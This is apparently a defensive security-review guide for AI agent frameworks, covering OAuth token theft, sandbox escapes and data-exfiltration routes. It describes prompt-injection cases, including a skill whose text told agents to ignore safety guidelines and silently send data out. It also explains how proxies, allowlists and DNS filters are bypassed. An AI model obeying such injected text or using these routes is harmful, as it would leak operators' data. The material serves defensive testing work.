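The operator connects the assistant through the proxy and consents at the calendar provider. Later, an attacker registers another program with the proxy and sends the operator a link that starts a login for that program. When the operator opens the link, the provider recognises the proxy's identity and the cookie from the earlier consent, so it skips the consent page. The proxy then sends a login code to the attacker's address, and the attacker exchanges it for a token that gives access to the operator's calendar through the proxy.

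Like Hardy's compiler, the proxy is a confused deputy, because it uses the operator's consent on behalf of a program the operator never approved. PKCE, the usual protection for login codes, doesn't help here. It requires whoever exchanges a code to know a secret created at the start of the login, and the attacker knows that secret because they started this login.

The proxy must show its own consent page for each program before it contacts the provider. The page must list the program's name, the scopes and the address that will receive the code. The reviewer can test this by connecting one dummy program, registering a second with a different address, and starting a login for the second in the same browser. If no consent page appears for the second program, the flaw is present.

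### What the 2026 surveys found

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 7,973 live servers through two search engines for internet-connected machines. Of these, 40.55% required no authentication, 29% used a fixed token or API key, and 30.45% used OAuth. Most of the servers in a random selection of those without authentication were tests or demonstrations, but one exposed more than 5,000 of a company's customer records.

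MCP makes authorisation optional, so an open server still complies with the protocol. The detailed rules matter mainly for servers that use OAuth. Zhou and colleagues could test 119 of these from start to finish, and every one had at least one flaw.

| Flaw | Servers affected, out of 119 |
|---|---|
| Anyone can register a program with any return address | 114 |
| The server accepts a login without PKCE or with a weaker form of it | 81 |
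| The consent page does not show the return address | 72 |

The researchers chose only servers that let programs register automatically, so the 114 don't represent all servers with OAuth. Of the 119, 81 also connected to an outside service on the user's behalf, so at least 76 had both open registration and an outside connection, which are two of the conditions for the confused deputy attack. The researchers didn't test whether servers check a token's audience or pass tokens on, so the study doesn't show how many comply with the passthrough ban.

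*Exposed by Design* (2026) reports that 380 of 414 servers (91.8%) lacked OAuth, compared with about 70% in the study by Zhou and colleagues. It also counted 687 shell-command tools that required no authentication, so an attacker could use them without stealing a token.

A hosting company's defaults may matter more than how careful individual developers are. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) found that no server hosted on the Smithery platform allowed access without authentication, while 35% of servers hosted elsewhere did. Smithery puts a single login system in front of every server it hosts. The 35% appears to be only seven servers, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

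### Context.ai and Vercel

Context.ai offered an office suite whose AI agents could act in a user's other applications. In March 2026, the company detected an intruder in its Amazon cloud environment and shut the environment down. The company said in *Security Update* (2026), published on April 19, that the intruder had probably also taken some users' OAuth tokens before the shutdown, and had apparently used one to enter the Google Workspace of Vercel, a website hosting company.

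Vercel was not a Context.ai customer, but at least one Vercel employee had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Context.ai says Vercel's settings appear to have permitted this. Vercel (2026) says the attacker took over the employee's Workspace account, then the employee's Vercel account, and then decrypted customers' environment variables that were not marked as sensitive. Neither company explains how the attacker went from having a token to controlling the whole account.

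Shutting down the servers that stored the tokens did not cancel the tokens, because Google decides whether to accept them. A narrower grant would have limited what the token could do, and an administrator can enforce this limit by approving each outside application and its scopes in advance. Vercel also warned customers that deleting a project doesn't cancel the secrets stored in it, so they had to replace those secrets first.

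### Salesloft Drift

Drift is an AI chat agent for sales teams, owned by Salesloft. The company said in a statement quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* that attackers had access to its GitHub account between March and June 2025. They then entered Drift's cloud environment and took the OAuth tokens that connected Drift to its customers' other services.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's account of the theft, reports that the attackers used the tokens from August 8 to at least August 18 to export data from Salesforce, where companies keep customer records. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's access and refresh tokens on August 20. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected.

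The tokens' scope and audience limited the direct damage. On August 9 the attackers also used tokens for Drift's email connection, but these gave access only to the mailboxes that users had connected, not to others in the same organisation. Elastic, a software company, found one exposed email account and no effect on its Salesforce data. According to Palo Alto Networks' *Salesforce-Connected Third-Party Drift Application Incident Response* (2025), the attackers reached the company's customer database but none of its products or services.

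However, the attackers searched the exported records for passwords and cloud access keys. If an employee had pasted a key into a support case, a token that could only read customer records could let them reach systems outside its scope. Reviewers estimating the damage a stolen read-only token could do should account for every secret in the data it can read.

Google confirmed the theft of the email tokens on August 28 and revoked them. It then advised Drift's customers to treat every token connected to the platform as compromised. After a breach of such a platform, operators should revoke all their connections to it immediately, without waiting for proof that each one was compromised. Salesloft says it has since replaced its credentials, shortened sessions on internal systems and reduced privileges.

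### The size of an AWS role

Agents that work in a company's cloud often use a role instead of an OAuth token. A role is a set of permissions for which Amazon Web Services (AWS) issues temporary credentials. *A Package Name Was All It Took* (Smith, 2026) reports research by Sergio Garcia of the security company BeyondTrust on Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a kit for building agents. One of its functions installs Python packages in a sandbox. Garcia found that a specially written package name could make the sandbox run a command that could read the temporary credentials of any role attached to the sandbox.

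The damage depends on that role.

| Role attached to the sandbox | What the thief gains in AWS |
|---|---|
| None | No credentials |
| Read access to one storage folder | The contents of that folder |
| Broad access to storage and databases | Everything the role can read or change there |

*How a Single DNS Loophole Exposes AI Agents to Command-and-Control Attacks*, a Security Buzz article on earlier BeyondTrust research into the same sandbox, describes the sandbox's role as giving broad access to AWS resources. The role's credentials expire, but a thief who can still run commands in the sandbox can collect new ones.

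AWS had to fix the flaw twice. The original code rejected a short list of dangerous characters and missed one. AWS (2026) released version 1.6.1, which checked the format of the name instead, but Garcia got around that check too. Version 1.18.1, released in July, makes the shell treat the name as plain text. AWS's *CVE-2026-16796* (2026) told customers not to pass untrusted or model-generated names to the function until they could update. The notice describes commands running inside the sandbox but does not mention the role's credentials, so a customer could easily underestimate the risk. The update does not reduce the role's permissions. The reviewer should list those permissions, compare them with what the agent's code needs, and remove the role if the code makes no AWS calls.

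### A revocation drill

The time for which a thief can use a refresh token has three parts:

exposure = time to notice + time to revoke + remaining life of the last access token

If nobody notices the theft for 144 hours, finding the right settings page takes three hours, and the last access token has an hour left, the thief has access for 148 hours. A drill measures how long it takes to find the page and how long the last token keeps working. The reviewer can shorten the time it takes to notice a theft with alerts for logins from new places, and should check during the drill that the alerts work.

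The drill needs a dummy account at the real provider, connected to the agent with the same scopes as the operator's account.

1. **Copy the tokens to a second computer.** Use the access token there for one harmless request to confirm that the copy works. If the provider supports DPoP, the request should fail without the private key.
2. **Wait for an alert.** Note whether the provider or the framework reports the new location, and how long it takes.
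3. **Start a clock and revoke the connection at the provider.** Use a different device from the one that runs the agent, since a real thief might control that one. Deleting the token from the framework does not count.
4. **Retry both copies.** The refresh token should fail immediately. Try the access token every minute until it fails, and record the time.
5. **Check tokens derived from the original.** Try any that an MCP server, broker or token exchange obtained through the same connection. For an AWS role, add a rule that denies credentials issued before the drill began, then test an old set.
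6. **Look for access that doesn't depend on the token.** A thief with the mail token might have added a forwarding rule, and one with a code-hosting token might have added a new key. Create one of these in advance and see whether the person running the drill finds it.
7. **Replace the secrets that the token could reach.** Search the dummy mailbox for a planted password and change it at the service that uses it.
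8. **Reconnect with the smallest scope that works.** Confirm that the agent can do its task and that the old copies still fail.

| Result | Fix |
|---|---|
| Nobody knew where to revoke the token | Write down the page and the responsible person for every connection |
| The access token worked long after revocation | Ask the provider for a shorter lifetime, or choose a narrower scope |
| The refresh token still worked | Revoke the application's whole grant, and report the fault to the provider |
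| A derived token still worked | Add its issuer to the list of places to revoke |
| The provider's log did not show the test request | Turn on fuller logging, or send requests through a broker that keeps its own log |

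## Checking where the agent can send data

An attacker with a stolen token can copy the mailbox from another computer. An attacker who can mislead the agent doesn't need the token, because the agent can read the mail and send it out itself. The reviewer therefore has to find every outbound call that the agent, its skills or the framework can make, and check what would block a call to an unapproved destination.

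### Routes for outbound calls

Approval prompts and network rules each cover only some of the routes an agent can use to send data. The operating system, a firewall or a proxy enforces a network rule when a program tries to connect.

| Route | Does an approval prompt usually cover it? | Does a network rule usually cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Web tools, such as page fetching | Often, by domain | Only if the rule applies to the framework's own process |
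| Skill scripts and other shell commands | It shows the command, but seldom every destination | Yes, if the command runs in a sandbox with network limits |
| Package installers | It shows the install command, but not what the package's own scripts contact | Yes, under the same condition |
| Links and images in an answer | No, because the agent calls no tool | No, because the reader's device or the chat platform makes the request |
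| Name lookups | No | Only if the rule covers lookups as well as connections |
| Email and messaging channels | Only if the operator requires approval for that tool | It covers the platform's host, but not the recipient |
| MCP servers and hooks | It may cover the tool call, but not the connections that follow | Only if they run inside the same boundary |
| The framework's own connections | No | Only if the rule applies to the whole framework |

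Links and images can also leak data, which is easy to overlook. An attacker's text can lead the model to write an image address that contains some of the operator's data. When a chat program displays the answer, it requests the image from the attacker's server, and the data ends up in that server's log. The reviewer should check whether each chat program loads outside images or link previews automatically. The fix is to turn that off and show the full address of a link before the reader opens it.

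Before connecting to a host by name, a computer queries the domain name system (DNS) for the host's address, and that query can reach a server run by the domain's owner. A script can therefore send data out by putting it in the host name, even if a firewall blocks the connection itself. The earlier BeyondTrust research into Amazon's AgentCore sandbox concerned a DNS gap of this kind.

The framework's own connections include the chat platforms, any update server and the model provider. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* points out that isolation does not change what goes to the model, so the provider still receives the prompts and the files the agent reads. The operator accepted this by choosing the provider, but the provider still belongs on the list of destinations.

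### Why a rule on the web tool does not bind a script

Even if the operator lets the web tool fetch pages only from the forecast server, the weather skill's script can still connect to any host. According to Suwansathit and colleagues, OpenClaw handles web fetches inside its runtime but passes shell commands to a separate process on the user's machine. This restriction is a check in the web tool's code, which a script doesn't run when it opens its own connection.

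Anthropic's documentation describes a sandbox for Claude Code that limits where shell commands can connect, but the list of allowed domains does not apply to WebFetch, the tool that reads web pages. Local MCP servers and hooks also run outside the sandbox, with the user's full access. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a similar division in its coding agent, Codex, where connectors, MCP servers and browser use have their own controls.

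Claude Code's sandbox accepts any domain that the user has permanently approved for WebFetch, so a user who approves a site for reading also allows scripts to send data there.

The operator can put every route behind one rule by running the whole agent in a container, a virtual machine or a sandbox that wraps the entire process. The operator also needs to limit the agent's file access. Anthropic's *Claude Code sandboxing* argues that network limits and file limits each fail without the other. A misled agent can send out private keys if its network access isn't limited. If only its network access is limited, it can get that access back by changing files that other programs trust, for instance by adding a hook that runs outside the sandbox.

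### Private data, untrusted content and outside communication

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (June 2025), the software developer Simon Willison argued that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. The attacker can use prompt injection to make the agent's tools read the data and send it out. Reviewers can therefore test for this risk by checking whether an agent has all three features.

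A single connection can meet all three conditions. GitHub's MCP server could read public bug reports written by strangers, access private repositories and create pull requests that exposed their contents. The home assistant's mail account also meets all three, because strangers can write to it, it holds private mail and it can send messages. Sophos' *The OpenClaw experiment is a warning shot for enterprise AI security* gives the example of an agent with one skill that reads inbound email and another that opens the user's password manager.

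Willison lists more than a dozen products, including ChatGPT, Google Bard and Slack, in which researchers had demonstrated such thefts since April 2023. The vendors fixed almost all of the flaws promptly, usually by blocking the route by which the data left. An operator who combines tools from several suppliers has no single vendor to do this. Even a single vendor can miss a route. Willison later described a demonstration by the security company PromptArmor against Antigravity, Google's coding tool. Hidden text in an online guide led the model to collect credentials and send them out through the tool's browser.

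Products that claim to detect malicious instructions do not change the argument much. If a filter stops 95% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who makes 20 attempts has a 64% chance that at least one gets through:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

Removing any one of Willison's three conditions prevents the theft, but only if the condition is removed completely, which is harder than it sounds.

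An agent without access to private data can't leak any. Private data has to include the files and tokens on the agent's own machine and everything the agent can reach over the network, such as an unprotected page on the operator's router.

Keeping untrusted content away from the model prevents outsiders from directing it, but this is close to impossible for an assistant with a mailbox. It also leaves other causes of leaks in place. A malicious skill script can send files without misleading the model, and the coding assistant that printed its environment variables exposed passwords with no attacker involved.

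Outside communication is the most useful condition to remove, because blocking it works against misled models, malicious scripts and honest mistakes. Blocking it requires closing every route in the table above. The block also has to hold across sessions, because an offline session can save private mail to a file or to memory, and a later session with network access can send it.

Removing any one of the three still leaves other kinds of damage possible. An agent with no way to send data can still delete files on a stranger's instructions, and an agent with no private data can still send spam.

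An operator who wants an assistant to answer mail can't permanently remove any of the conditions, but can remove one for each task. For example, the session that reads new mail could have no tool for sending, and the session that sends could start only when the operator asks and write only to existing contacts. The reviewer should then apply the test to each kind of session and to any storage the sessions share.

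### The "What Would Elon Do?" skill

In early 2026, Cisco security researchers Chang, Narajala and Habler ran a third-party skill called "What Would Elon Do?" on OpenClaw and examined it with a scanner they had built. The skill's own text contained malicious instructions, so the attack did not require an email from an outsider. The text instructed the agent to ignore its safety guidelines and, without asking, run a command that sent data to a server controlled by the skill's author. The user received no notice that this had happened.

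The scanner reported nine findings, two of them critical and five of high severity. The two critical findings describe the same act, because one is that the skill sends data and the other is that it gives the instruction to do so without asking. The high-severity findings included shell commands embedded in the skill's workflow. Somebody had inflated the skill's ranking to first in the repository, so its popularity was not evidence that anyone had checked it.

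Chang and colleagues conclude that OpenClaw "fails decisively", which is a fair judgment of its default settings. They also warn that agents can leak data in ways that get past proxies and other conventional controls. But this skill made an ordinary request to its author's server, so a proxy that allowed connections only to the hosts the skill needed would have blocked it, regardless of the instructions in the skill's text. They do not estimate how many people ran the skill or what data it took from them.

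### Comparing the controls

An operator can limit outbound calls in five main ways, and most setups need more than one.

| Control | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| No network | Every connection from the isolated process | Tools and services that run outside it |
| Host allowlist | Connections to hosts that nobody approved | Misuse of an approved host |
| Enforcing proxy | Programs that try to avoid the allowlist | Traffic with another path out |
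| Approval for each new host | Unfamiliar destinations, if the user reads the prompt | Hosts the user approves from habit |
| Tying each token to its service | Tokens sent to the wrong host | Private data sent without a token |

Cutting off the network is the simplest control to verify, but it would stop the weather skill from working. Codex's cloud version uses a compromise that suits programming. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, network access is available during setup for installing software, and the agent then works offline by default. Codex also removes the environment's configured secrets before the agent starts.

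A proxy, a program that relays connections and can refuse them, usually enforces the allowlist. This works only if programs can't reach the network another way. Claude Code's sandbox gives commands no direct route to the network, so a program that ignores the proxy settings, as most database drivers do, can't connect even to an allowed host.

OpenClaw's optional proxy support is weaker. According to OpenClaw's *Network proxy*, this feature redirects ordinary web traffic from OpenClaw's own processes, but raw network connections and other programs that OpenClaw starts may bypass the proxy, and its connection to the chat system IRC always does. A skill script that ignores the proxy settings would therefore connect directly. The operator can fix this with a firewall rule that lets only the proxy reach the internet, or with a sandbox such as OpenShell. Cisco describes OpenShell as refusing network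 access by default and enforcing its rules from outside the agent.

A proxy failure can also remove the restriction. Anthropic's *Network proxy* warns that if Claude's desktop app cannot download the script that selects its proxy, the app connects directly. OpenClaw handles a similar fault more safely. If the operator turns on the proxy without giving a valid address, the processes that the proxy is meant to protect do not start.

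Requiring approval for each new host suits work whose destinations nobody can list beforehand. *Running Codex safely* describes OpenAI's policy for its own staff, which allows expected hosts, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for the rest. This reduces the number of prompts and so limits the approval fatigue described earlier.

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model usually makes this decision instead of the user. The agent lists the hosts a sandboxed command needs, the second model reviews the list and the command, and any approval applies only to that command. This is narrower than an approval that lasts the whole session, but the decision again depends on a model's judgement. Willison reports that auto mode is now the default on the Pro, Max and Team plans. An operator who wants a fixed boundary can turn on the strict allowlist, which blocks sandboxed commands from reaching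 any unlisted host.

### Four tokens and ten hosts

An allowlist permits connections to a host without regard to which credential a request carries. Suppose the assistant holds tokens for mail, calendar, code hosting and chat, and its allowlist has ten hosts. Any of the four tokens can go to any of the ten hosts:

4 × 10 = 40 token-host pairs

If each token works with one service at one host, only four of the 40 pairs of token and host are useful. The other 36 could only leak a token, for example if a faulty script sent the code-hosting token to the forecast server, which logged it. Tying each token to its own host leaves only the four useful pairs. The benefit grows with the allowlist, because each new host would otherwise add four more pairs.

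Host binding restricts which hosts a token can be sent to, so the operator can use it even if the service doesn't check the token's audience, unlike the audience restriction described earlier.

Claude Code can do this with masking. A sandboxed command receives a placeholder, and the proxy replaces it with the real token as the request leaves. Each masked token can have an `injectHosts` list of the hosts that may receive the real value. Without the list, the proxy supplies the real token to every allowed host. Four masked tokens without `injectHosts` therefore still have 40 pairs, and the proxy itself would deliver a token to the wrong server. The reviewer should look for masked tokens that lack the list.

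Masking also requires the proxy to decrypt traffic, which is an experimental setting. Without it, the service receives the placeholder and the login fails, but the token isn't exposed. On Linux, if the operator masks part of a credential file with a pattern that matches nothing, Claude Code by default leaves the real file readable, which exposes the token.

Auth0's Token Vault command-line program limits which hosts each token can be sent to. A GitHub token can go only to `api.github.com`, but a Gmail token can go to any host under `googleapis.com`, which covers much more than Gmail. Nous Research's *Egress credential-injection proxy (iron-proxy)* describes a proxy for Hermes that keeps the real keys outside the sandbox. The proxy initially supported only Docker sandboxes, so the reviewer should check that the operator's sandbox type uses it.

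### What an allowlist misses

Many useful hosts accept uploads from anyone. If `github.com` is on the allowlist, a misled agent can publish private files in an attacker's repository. Host binding doesn't stop this, because the attacker can supply a token for their own account, and that token goes to the right service.

Ready-made allowlists often include such hosts. Apache Magpie, an Apache Software Foundation project, provides a proxy that allows GitHub, Google's APIs and PyPI, the main registry of Python packages, by default. These are reasonable choices for a programmer, but an agent could also send data out through them. Anthropic warns about the same problem with broad domains such as `github.com`.

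To close this gap, a proxy has to decrypt each request and check which account or repository it concerns. Blocking only uploads is not enough, because a request to read a page can carry data in its URL. For many operators, a tool that performs one fixed action will be simpler than a proxy with detailed rules. For example, if the assistant only has to read bug reports from one repository, a tool can do just that, and scripts then need no access to GitHub.

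A proxy that doesn't decrypt traffic also has to rely on the host name the program gives when it connects. Some large hosting services serve many sites from the same machines, so a program can name an allowed site when it opens the encrypted connection and then request a different site inside it. This technique is called domain fronting, and Claude Code's proxy can miss it by default. The experimental setting that decrypts traffic for masking does not filter what it decrypts, so an operator concerned about fronting needs a separate proxy that filters content.

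### Requests to internal addresses

A weak filter may also allow server-side request forgery, in which an attacker causes the agent to send requests to services that outsiders cannot reach. The target might be a database on the same computer, a printer on the home network, or a cloud provider's metadata service, which can give out temporary credentials for the machine's role. The agent is then a confused deputy, meaning a program tricked into using its own access on an attacker's behalf.

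Filters usually fail because they check one thing and connect to another.

- A filter looks for internal addresses in the text of the request, but the attacker uses an ordinary name that resolves to one.
- It looks up the name and approves the address, but the program looks it up again when it connects and gets a different answer. This is DNS rebinding.
- It checks the original address, and the server that answers redirects the program to an internal one.
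- It recognises the usual form of an internal address, but not the same address written inside a newer IPv6 address.

OpenClaw's web tools had a flaw of this kind. According to OSV's *GHSA-8mvx-p2r9-r375*, the tools looked up a host name and checked the resulting address, but if the computer's environment contained proxy settings, the request could go through the proxy without being tied to that address. Version 2026.3.2 keeps untrusted web requests tied to the checked address.

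The general fix is to look up the hostname once, check every address returned, connect only to a checked address, and repeat these steps after each redirect. Clawbox, a proxy for agents, doesn't need the last step because it doesn't follow redirects. OpenClaw publishes a list of internal and reserved address ranges that an operator's proxy should block, but does not enforce the list at the proxy.

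Current coding agents differ in which addresses they block. Claude Code's proxy refuses to connect to an allowed name that resolves only to local addresses, which include the machine itself and the metadata service. Before version 2.1.284, it connected to whatever address the name resolved to. It still connects if an allowed name resolves to an address on a private company network. Codex's proxy blocks private networks unless the operator makes an exception, but OpenAI describes its check against DNS rebinding as best-effort and recommends a lower-level control where an attacker might manipulate DNS.

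### Network defaults in OpenClaw, Claude Code and Codex

The three frameworks start from quite different positions. The table follows their documentation from June to October 2026, including OpenClaw's *Sandboxing*.

| Setting | OpenClaw | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox for shell commands | Off | Off | On |
| Network for shell commands by default | The host's full access | The host's full access, after the usual permission checks | None, and a command that needs it requires approval |
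| When the operator turns the control on | The Docker sandbox has no network | The allowlist starts empty, and in manual use a new host brings up a prompt | Turning on the network gives full access unless the operator also turns on the proxy |
| Outside the control | The gateway, and commands with elevated permission | WebFetch, file tools, local MCP servers and hooks | Connectors, MCP servers and browser use |
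| If the sandbox cannot start | A missing default image stops the run | Commands run without a sandbox | On macOS, Codex refuses the command |

Codex has the safest default for shell commands because it gives them no network access. But one setting gives them unrestricted access, so the reviewer should check for the proxy whenever the network is on. Codex's web search uses an index kept by OpenAI instead of live pages, which reduces exposure to text planted to manipulate the agent.

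In Claude Code, the operator can set `failIfUnavailable` to make the program exit if the sandbox can't start. The reviewer should also test an empty allowlist, because until version 2.0.55, Claude Code's sandbox treated one as permission to connect anywhere (CVE-2025-66479).

Once turned on, OpenClaw's sandbox blocks network access by default, so package installs fail inside it, and the weather script would too. An operator who needs the forecast has to give the container network access, and should then add a firewall or proxy that allows connections only to the forecast server.

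There is little evidence of how these defaults affect safety or usefulness. Anthropic has reported that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in its own use, but that figure measures convenience and not how many thefts were prevented. A strict default can also lead people to weaken it. *Claude Code Sandbox* (Emanuel, 2026), one developer's account, describes a software company whose tests could not run inside the sandbox. The company therefore opened all local sockets, the connection points that programs on the same computer use to exchange data. It judged the risk acceptable because the alternative was to run more commands with no sandbox. On a computer with Docker, however, those sockets may include the one that allows the sandbox escape described earlier.

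### A test with a listening server

The reviewer can test every route with a harmless server that records requests and returns a short page. The server should be on a separate machine with a public address. If it is on the agent's own machine or network, a filter for internal addresses may block the connection, and the reviewer could wrongly conclude that an allowlist is in place.

Two host names should point to this server, only one of them on the allowlist. As in the token audit, each test uses its own random marker, and the agent has only dummy accounts and data. The expected results below apply when the assistant's operator wants all unlisted hosts refused.

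| Route | Test | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Control case | Request the allowed name through the web tool and from a script | Both requests arrive |
| Web tool | Request the unlisted name | Nothing arrives |
| Shell command or skill script | Request the unlisted name, once using the proxy settings and once ignoring them | Nothing arrives |
| Package installer | Install a test package whose install script contacts the unlisted name | Nothing arrives, even if the package installs |
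| Link or image | Have the agent write an answer with a link and an image at the unlisted name, then view it in each chat program | Nothing arrives unless the reader opens the link |
| Name lookup | Look up a marked name in a domain whose DNS server the reviewer runs | The DNS server receives no query |
| Messaging channel | Ask the agent to send a marker to a dummy account outside the contacts | A refusal or a prompt that names the recipient, and no message before approval |
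| MCP server or hook | Install a harmless one that contacts the unlisted name | Nothing arrives |
| Redirect | Have the allowed name redirect to the unlisted one | Only the request to the allowed name arrives |
| Internal address | Start a second listening server on the agent's machine and request an allowed name that resolves to it | Nothing arrives at the second server |
| Token binding | Send a request with a masked dummy mail token to the allowed name | The request contains no real token |
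| Framework's own connections | Leave the agent idle for a day and record its traffic at the firewall | Connections only to hosts the operator has listed |
| Proxy failure | Stop the proxy and repeat the control case | Nothing arrives |

An empty server log doesn't prove that a rule worked, since the server may have been down or the agent may have declined to make the request. The reviewer should run the control case before and after each group of tests, and check the framework's log for the attempted call. If the model might refuse, the reviewer can run the script or tool directly.

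OpenClaw automates part of this with `openclaw proxy validate`. The command starts a temporary server on the local machine and tries to reach it through the proxy. If the server's random token comes back, the proxy has forwarded a request it should have blocked. For other addresses that should be blocked, OpenClaw treats a connection error as inconclusive, because the error might have a cause other than blocking. OpenClaw also has a debugging function that records traffic sent through a local proxy. It cannot record connections that bypass that proxy, so the idle test needs a recording at the firewall.

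The MCP test will probably fail if Claude Code's command sandbox is the only protection, because local MCP servers run outside it. The operator then has to isolate the whole process, or accept that data can leave through those servers and record this in the table of parties and resources. The reviewer should repeat the tests in every permission mode the operator uses. In the mode that skips permission prompts, Claude Code lets sandboxed commands reach unlisted hosts unless the operator has locked the allowlist, so a setup that passes with prompts on may fail when the agent runs unattended without them.

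## Sorting the findings into ordinary application flaws and flaws particular to agents

The reviewer now has a list of failed tests, which might include a token with too wide a scope and a script that reached the listening server. Sorting the failures by cause shows who can fix each one. A patch can usually remove an ordinary application flaw. If a finding depends on the model following instructions in an outsider's text, no patch reliably removes the cause, so the operator has to limit what the agent can do.

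*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) provides a useful definition for sorting the findings. It calls a vulnerability "LLM-in-the-loop" if exploiting it requires a language model to do something. The model might write code that another program runs, choose a tool or its arguments, or produce output that another program handles unsafely.

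To apply the definition, the reviewer repeats the attack without the model, using only the authority the attacker already has. If the attack still works, the flaw is ordinary. The token-rotation flaw CVE-2026-32922 is ordinary because a caller with a pairing token could exploit it without sending the agent a message. The flaw that lets a meeting invitation make the agent forward mail is particular to agents, because the stranger who wrote the invitation cannot call the mail tool. Many findings involve both kinds of flaw, so the reviewer should split them into steps and sort each step.

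### Flaw families and their conventional counterparts

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a public catalogue that gives each type of software weakness a number. Most findings in a review of an agent framework fit an existing entry.

| Flaw family | Conventional counterpart | CWE | What differs when a model chooses the actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gateway doesn't check a role or scope | A web application with a faulty permission check | 863, incorrect authorisation | Nothing, if the caller connects directly |
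| An allowlist compares changeable names | A login that trusts a display name | 290, spoofing | The impostor can use the agent's tools by asking in plain words |
| A third-party skill runs with the operator's authority | A malicious software package | 829, functionality from an untrusted source | The skill's prose can act through other tools, so reading its code is not enough |
| A filter misreads a shell command | An incomplete blocklist | 184, incomplete list of disallowed inputs | The model writes new commands all the time and may reword one that the filter refused |
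| An approval prompt doesn't match the action | A misleading confirmation window | 436, interpretation conflict | The model may have written the description |
| A script prints a secret | A password in a debugging log | 532, secrets in a log file | The secret enters the context window, where an outsider's text may draw it out |
| A stolen token works for months | A login session that never ends | 613, insufficient session expiration | Little, though one agent often holds tokens for several accounts |
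| A web tool reaches internal addresses | Server-side request forgery | 918 | A web page can suggest the address |
| A sandbox checks a file, then opens a different one | A race condition | 367 | A misled agent can run the attacker's code inside the sandbox |
| An outsider's text leads to a permitted action | A confused deputy | 441, with 1427 for the prompt | Every permission check can pass, and no filter reliably separates instructions from data |

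OpenClaw's advisories use seven of these numbers. For example, OSV's *GHSA-rw39-5899-8mxp* (2026) assigns CWE-436 to a mismatch in the approval display for commands on connected machines. GCVE's *CVE-2026-44995* (2026) assigns CWE-829 to a flaw that let a project's settings make an MCP server load an attacker's code at startup. The other numbers in the table are the closest entries in the catalogue.

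### The study of 470 OpenClaw advisories

In the largest published attempt to sort one framework's flaws, Suwansathit and colleagues grouped 470 OpenClaw advisories by the component where the flaw occurred. They also mapped each component to the attack stages at which someone could exploit it, and compared the code before and after the fix for selected flaws. The advisories were filed between January 31 and April 15, 2026, in three waves: 73 from a coordinated audit, 150 more in the last twelve days of February, and 247 from March onwards.

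| Component | February snapshot (190) | April total (470) |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 40 | 121 (25.7%) |
| Channel adapters | 35 | 119 (25.3%) |
| Command policy | 46 | 77 (16.4%) |
| Tools | 40 | 69 (14.7%) |
| Sandbox container | 17 | 39 (8.3%) |
| Skills and plugins | 7 | 28 (6.0%) |
| Context window | 5 | 11 (2.3%) |
| Operating system of the host | 0 | 3 (0.6%) |
| Connection to the model provider | 0 | 2 (0.4%) |
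| Messages between agents | 0 | 1 (0.2%) |

The first five components have close equivalents in ordinary software: a server, connectors to other services, a command filter, code that handles files and web pages, and a container. Together they account for nine tenths of the April total:

121 + 119 + 77 + 69 + 39 = 425

425 ÷ 470 ≈ 90.4%

Their share was slightly higher in February, at 178 of 190 (93.7%). Skills and the context window, the two components most closely tied to the model, had 39 advisories in April (8.3%).

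The study gives a finer breakdown only for the February advisories. The 30 then filed against file and process tools cover four kinds of flaw that are also familiar from web servers. Eight let a path escape its permitted folder, seven bypassed the filter for internal addresses, seven exhausted memory or other resources, and eight placed unchecked text in files that control system services.

The study doesn't explain how the researchers assigned advisories to components or whether anyone checked the assignments. The counts for the smaller categories seem unreliable. For example, the researchers discuss a flaw in messages between agents, which OpenClaw fixed in February, but the February snapshot has no advisories in that category. Moving a few advisories would matter for a category of 11 but would hardly affect the 425.

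Suwansathit and colleagues conclude that OpenClaw's main problem is that each component makes its own trust decisions and assumes its inputs come from cooperative sources. They recommend a single policy check based on where a request came from and what it would do. They also argue that agent frameworks pose a class of problem that "differs structurally" from those of conventional software, because an attacker can steer the model without running any code or breaking any rule.

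The counts give that argument little support. Scattered checks are an old problem, and Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation addressed it in 1975. Even the 28 advisories for skills and plugins include ordinary mistakes, such as a plugin installer that let files end up outside their folder.

Two broader studies found much the same. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 GitHub advisories that mentioned language-model components and found no new type of coding weakness. The most common weaknesses were code injection, command injection and unsafe loading of data. Ma and colleagues collected 2,888 vulnerabilities in 230 open-source AI components, which five researchers reviewed by hand. Only 41 (1.4%) required a model for the attack to work, and the model chose a tool or its arguments in just seven of those. Many of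 the components were libraries, though, so an agent with access to a mailbox and a shell could have a higher share of flaws that depend on the model.

### Why the counts cannot settle the argument

A component's name shows where a flaw is, but not whether an attacker needs the model to reach it. GitLab's *GHSA-7jm2-g593-4qrc* (2026) describes an OpenClaw flaw in which a model misled by prompt injection could change protected settings, including the sandbox policy and the gateway's authentication. The flawed check was in the code for changing the gateway's configuration, so a count by component could reasonably list it under the gateway, even though the attack as described needs a misled model. The command policy is similarly ambiguous. Filtering command text is an old technique, but OpenClaw needs a filter largely because a model writes the commands.

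A larger problem is that advisories record only what a project accepts as a flaw. OpenClaw's security policy excludes prompt injection that bypasses no control, and the project closes such reports, so the attack most particular to agents usually produces no advisory. Yet the project's trust page lists prompt injection first among its risks and states that "nothing is out of scope". By contrast, an ordinary mistake repeated in 13 channel adapters produces 13 advisories. The 11 advisories for the context window are therefore a poor measure of how often outsiders mislead OpenClaw agents.

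Totals also depend on the date and the counting rule. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) found 602 published advisories for OpenClaw by May 15, a month after the end of the 470-advisory study. *ASTELD* (2026), a proposed classification for AI agents, notes that public trackers and security vendors reported different totals because they grouped records differently.

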